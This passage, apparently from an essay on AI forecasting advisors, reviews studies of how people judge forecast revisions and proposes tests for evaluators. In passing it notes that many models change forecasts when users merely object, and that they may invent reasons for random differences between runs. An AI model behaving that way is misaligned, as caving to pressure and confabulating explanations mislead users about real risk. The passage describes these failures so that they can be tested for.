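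Without the message, participants rated health authorities' expertise at 5.30 when the passages emphasized consistency and 4.91 when they emphasized change. With it, the ratings were 5.01 and 5.09. The message removed the penalty for change, but more than half of this effect came from lower ratings when the passages emphasized consistency. A general warning that forecasts may change could therefore make a steady advisor seem less expert. Explaining an actual revision when it happens might avoid this, but the researchers didn't test that.

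*Changing Minds, Gaining Trust* (Lande-Brenner and Mayo, 2025) reports that people place more trust in those who change their views in response to new information than in those who hold firm, especially when the information is objective. This suggests that people can reward justified revision, but the finding comes from a conference abstract that gives no sample or effect sizes.

Consistency can also earn trust for reasons other than accuracy. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) found that people associate consistency with skill, which encourages others to act consistently. In *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), participants read about an executive who had almost finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. In one experiment, 602 people could send money to a partner who had supposedly chosen either to finish the product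 or to stop. They sent 60% of their money to partners who chose to finish and 47% to those who chose to stop.

That experiment tested reactions to keeping a commitment, not to revising a probability. In a related experiment with 429 people, finishing the product improved the executive's ratings for integrity and benevolence more clearly than for ability. An AI advisor needs a reputation for good forecasts, so it has little reason to imitate the executive who carried on. But the results suggest that some users may mistake an honest revision for unreliability.

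People also infer too much from a revised forecast. *When probabilities change* reports that they expect the next revision to go in the same direction, even when the two forecasts come from different experts. After a rise from 60% to 70%, for example, they expect another rise, unless they learn that an even earlier forecast was 70%. When an event occurred, people also judged a forecast that had fallen from 50% to 40% to be less accurate than a single forecast of 40%.

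These studies suggest that people penalize unexplained changes, but usually less than they penalize errors. None of the experiments showed people the same revisions with and without supporting evidence, which would be the most direct way to compare their reactions to good updating and jitter.

### Trust that carries over between tasks

An AI advisor's reputation may also depend on work unrelated to forecasting. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people in the United States use a simulated AI assistant with scripted answers. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each person did all three tasks, in varying order, with ten items per task.

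For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. People who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with about 3 to 4 points more. The researchers count this as a mistake because they assume a rational user would start afresh with each task. But some carry-over is reasonable, since a system's performance on one task can be weak evidence of its general quality.

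Within a task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Suppose someone is 70% confident in an AI, and that confidence is as firm as if they had seen it give ten answers, seven of them correct. One wrong answer should lower their confidence to 64%, but half the required change would lower it only to 67%. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the researchers estimated how firm people's beliefs were from their answers to hypothetical questions, and errors in those estimates would also make people seem to update too little.

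These participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they believed it was accurate, and after every item they learned whether it was right. Someone who asks for forecasts may wait months to find out whether the first one was right. In the meantime, trust the AI earned by drafting emails or correcting grammar could influence their decisions. A forecasting advisor should therefore show its forecasting record separately from its record on other tasks.

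### Requirements that evaluators can test

An advisor should say what changed and why, because a user who sees only that 30% has become 38% can't tell whether the change had a reason or the model's answer varied at random. The reason might be a new report, an approaching deadline or a closer reading of the question's rules. An evaluator can check an explanation by removing the report it cites and running the forecast again several times. If the report caused the rise, the average should return to about 30%. The evaluator should also give the advisor the same evidence twice and count how often it invents a reason for a random difference.

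Users should be able to see earlier forecasts with their dates, so that they can check the advisor's record and notice when a revision just reverses the last one. Showing those forecasts to the model may make its new ones worse, because models can become overconfident when they see their own previous answers. The software could store the history, ask the model for a fresh forecast, and only then show the user both. To test whether earlier forecasts influence the model too much, an evaluator could give it identical evidence in every run, but tell it that its previous forecast was 20% in some runs and 60% in others. The new forecasts should be about the same.

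An AI advisor can help users decide whether to wait for more evidence by naming the evidence that would change its forecast. For example, it might give a 30% chance of a flood, rising to 45% if Thursday's river report shows high water and falling to 25% if it doesn't. If the advisor thinks high water has a 25% chance, these numbers are consistent, because 0.25 × 45% + 0.75 × 25% = 30%. An evaluator can check that average before Thursday, then compare the advisor's forecast after the report with the one it predicted.

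When a user disagrees without giving a reason, the forecast should barely move, although many models change it under this kind of pressure. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp* compares a trustworthy AI advisor to a doctor, who serves a patient's health rather than simply the patient's preferences. But an advisor that ignored everything users told it would be no better than one that gave in to pressure. An evaluator should therefore compare three versions of a conversation. In the first, the user only objects. In the second, the user also mentions a relevant fact, such as a newly closed floodgate. In the third, the same fact comes from a neutral report. The forecast should hardly change in the first and should change by about the same amount in the other two, provided the sources are equally reliable.

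Finally, an advisor should flag changes caused by a new model version. Suppose the flood forecast rises from 30% to 37% on the day of an upgrade. The developer can run the new version on the previous day's saved evidence, enough times to average out the noise. If the average is 36%, the upgrade caused six points of the rise and the day's news caused only one. The shop owner may still be right to buy protection if the new version has a better record, but should know that the flood risk has hardly changed since the day before.
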